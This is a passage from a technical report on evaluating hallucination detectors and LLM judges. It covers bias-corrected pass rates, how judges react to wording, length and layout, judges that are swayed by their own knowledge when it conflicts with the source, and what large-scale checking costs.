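The corrected average is exactly right, but the gap between the two summarisers has grown from 18 points to 28. The formula divides every difference in pass rates by its denominator, here 0.65, so it enlarges differences due to style as much as those due to accuracy. Applying this correction to a leaderboard would therefore make it more misleading.

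The user can avoid this by labelling output from each summariser separately. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also examines a method called PPI++, which requires such labels. It starts from the share of supported claims in the hand-labelled sample and adds

λ · (p_all − p_sample)

where p_all and p_sample are the detector's pass rates on all claims and on the sample, and λ (unrelated to the one in gradient reversal) is a weight chosen to reduce random error. If people find 78% of the sampled claims supported, the detector passes 70% of the sample and 73% of all claims, and λ is 0.6, the estimate is 78% + 0.6 × 3%, or 79.8%. The price is a new set of labels for every system. At 200 claims each, ten summarisers need 2,000 labels.

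Checking only the claims that a detector rejects takes less work. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), a study of CV summaries written by language models, examined 50 sentences to which MiniCheck had given a support probability below 0.6. One of the researchers and two LLM judges labelled the sentences independently, and all three classified a large majority as paraphrases. *Bias in the Tails* concludes that MiniCheck's counts are upper limits on the amount of unsupported content. That holds only if MiniCheck missed few unsupported sentences. The audit couldn't test this because it covered only low-scoring sentences.

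None of these corrections changes how a detector responds to a particular text. If paraphrasing an accurate claim lowers its score by 0.3, it will still do so after the user moves the threshold or corrects the average. A lower threshold may let the paraphrase pass, but it will also let through more unsupported claims that copy the source almost word for word.

### How LLM judges respond to wording and length

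Ramprasad and Wallace found that harmless edits and filler affected the ChatGPT judge, which used GPT-4o-mini, less than the other detectors they tested. Newer evidence broadly suggests that LLM judges are robust to changes in wording, but the evidence on length is more mixed. Much of this newer evidence comes from tasks other than checking a text against a source.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest recent test. Seven judges assessed whether scientific and other claims went further than their evidence. Some edits changed only the form of a claim, and others made it broader or more certain. Three annotators decided which edits changed the correct verdict. On average, changes of format reversed 2.9% of the judges' verdicts, changes of register (such as a more formal tone) reversed 5.3%, and reordering reversed 8.4%. Edits that should have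 changed the verdict did so in only 32% of cases.

The low rates for harmless edits are partly a result of the method. The judges gave graded scores, and the researchers chose cutoffs at which each judge kept its verdict on at least 90% of harmless edits. The number of real changes the judges missed at those cutoffs is more informative. They reacted to 44.5% of edits that strengthened a quantifier, for example from "some" to "all", but to only 21.0% of edits that removed a hedge. A judge can therefore be stable and still pass "the method improves performance" when the source says only that it may.

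Chen and colleagues had also planned to test padding, but their annotators couldn't agree on which padded claims kept their meaning. Some of the padding used phrases such as "as is well known", which look like filler but add a claim that the evidence doesn't show. In the first batch of 46 padded claims, most annotators saw a change of meaning in 67% of cases. After a program filtered out such phrases, this fell to 11%, but the annotators still disagreed about additions that identified something more precisely. The researchers dropped the length edits, so their figures don't measure the effect of length or filler.

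Evidence on length comes mainly from tests where a judge picks the better of two answers. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found almost no correlation between length and verdicts (at most about 0.01) for 21 judges, including models released as late as March 2026. But *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that two Gemini models and a Llama model clearly preferred padded answers, while Claude slightly favoured shorter ones and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. The results may differ because the first test used answers that naturally varied in length and in many other ways, while the second compared original answers with expanded versions. The second design better isolates the effect of length.

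In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) padded the worse of two answers to about twice its length. They counted a judge as robust on an item only if it chose correctly both with and without the padding. Of 245 hard items, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was robust on 84.7% and GPT-4o-mini on 10.6%. This measure combines accuracy with stability, and GPT-4o-mini was often wrong before any padding. Llama 3.3 70B shows sensitivity to length more clearly. It stayed correct on 73.9% of items when the answers were restyled, but on only 32.2% when the worse one was padded.

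Layout can affect scores more than wording does. In *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), four judges graded essays and assessed harmful content. Extra spaces, blank lines and indentation generally affected their scores more than paraphrasing did. Most tests used only ten texts, so one changed verdict moves the result by ten points. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), judges rated how relevant passages were to search queries. Switching between active and passive voice made almost no difference, but they rated short passages lower than longer ones with the same meaning.

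LLM judges' verdicts also depend on how their instructions are worded. Specialised checkers such as MiniCheck don't have this problem because they take only a source and a claim. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 judges and found that, for nearly every judge and task, agreement between verdicts was lower when the prompt was reworded than when the same prompt was run again. A team that uses an LLM judge should therefore keep the judge's prompt fixed when comparing systems, and repeat any stability test if it changes the prompt or the model.

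### Judges that rely on their own knowledge

An LLM judge's knowledge of the world is a disadvantage when the source contradicts it. Under the strict definition of factual consistency, the judge has to follow the source. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* uses ConflictBank, a collection of false claims and documents that support them, to test whether judges do this.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ConflictBank*, built the collection in four steps:

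1. They took facts from Wikidata, a public database, such as "Elon Musk is the CEO of Tesla".
2. They replaced one entity with another of the same type. In some versions they also moved the claim into the future ("the CEO of Google in 2035") or described a different person with the same name, so that the new claim didn't directly contradict the old one.
3. A Llama model wrote a passage supporting each claim in the style of Wikipedia, a book or a news article.
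4. Filters removed refusals, passages that an NLI model didn't find to support their claim, and altered passages that didn't conflict with the original one.

When the source is an altered passage, the false claim is supported and the true claim is a hallucination. GPT-4o-mini preferred the unsupported text in about 3% of cases when the source contradicted its knowledge, and in about 0.2% otherwise. Both error rates are low, but the third and fourth steps probably made the task easier than usual, since the passages were written to support a single claim and the NLI filter kept only those that clearly did.

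Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) report larger effects in *Judging Against the Reference*. They asked 13 judges to mark answers against a reference answer, then replaced the reference with a wrong one. A judge that follows the reference should now accept answers that match the wrong one. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about what guessing would achieve. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets. A Qwen model lost up to 49 points, but a version that reasons before answering lost at most 14.

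The judges had little trouble when the replacement answer matched what they had learned in training, so the failures came from conflict with that knowledge rather than from the replacement itself. Detailed instructions, worked examples and requests for step-by-step reasoning didn't solve the problem. The random replacements were often absurd, such as a person who isn't a footballer as the answer to a question about goalkeepers, and plausible ones usually did less harm. A short reference answer also gives the judge less evidence against what it learned than a full source document would.

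*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) tested newer judges on a task closer to hallucination detection. Nine models turned true, altered and fictional facts about Czech and Slovak subjects into sentences, and judges rated how faithful the sentences were to those facts on a scale of 1 to 5. Kimi K3 rated sentences from altered facts 0.05 points lower than those from true facts, and DeepSeek V4 Pro rated them 0.18 points lower.

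Human ratings of 648 sentences suggest that the judges caused much of this difference. Kimi K3 scored sentences 0.35 points higher than people did when the facts were true, but only 0.16 points higher when the facts were altered. This gap of 0.19 points is several times the overall penalty of 0.05 in Kimi K3's scores. The gap is small on a five-point scale, but large enough to produce a false finding about the models under test.

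A newsroom summarising ordinary reports may rarely notice such a bias. It matters more for sources that contain fiction, outdated figures or new events, because these often conflict with what the judge learned in training. Small checkers may have the same weakness, since they are built on models that also learned facts in training, but these experiments tested only general language models.

### The price of checking with a language model

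Si and colleagues give the cost of checking 1,200 examples, from which the table calculates the cost of a million checks.

| Detector | Macro-F1 | Cost of a million checks |
|---|---|---|
| FaithLens (their own, 8 billion parameters) | 86.4 | $83 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning | 76.8 | $670 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 84.4 | $1,000 |
| o3 | 82.1 | $7,300 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 | $12,750 |
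| o1 | 76.8 | $117,000 |

The choice of judge matters almost as much as the choice between a judge and a small checker. DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning came within two points of GPT-5.2 at less than a tenth of the price. It still cost twelve times as much as FaithLens, assuming FaithLens runs on a graphics processor rented at $0.80 an hour. These models date from 2024 and 2025. The table reports accuracy on a standard benchmark, so it doesn't show which detector is most stable under rewording.

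Long sources make each claim more expensive to check. The 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested cost between $0.15 and $5.00 per million input tokens in April 2026. The average source in ClaimVerify is 1,841 words, or roughly 2,500 tokens. Checking a million claims against sources of that length, with one reading per claim, would cost about $375 with the cheapest judges and $12,500 with the most expensive, excluding any charge for output. Running the judge ten times per claim to reduce random variation would multiply these costs by ten.

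A developer could save money by checking every claim with a small detector and sending only the rejected ones to a judge. If the small detector rejects 20% of claims, a million checks with FaithLens and GPT-5.2 would cost about $83 + 0.20 × $12,750, or $2,633. The judge could correct the small detector's wrong rejections of accurate paraphrases. But it would not check unsupported claims that the detector had accepted, for instance because they copied most of their words from the source, so the developer would also have to send it a random sample of the accepted claims.
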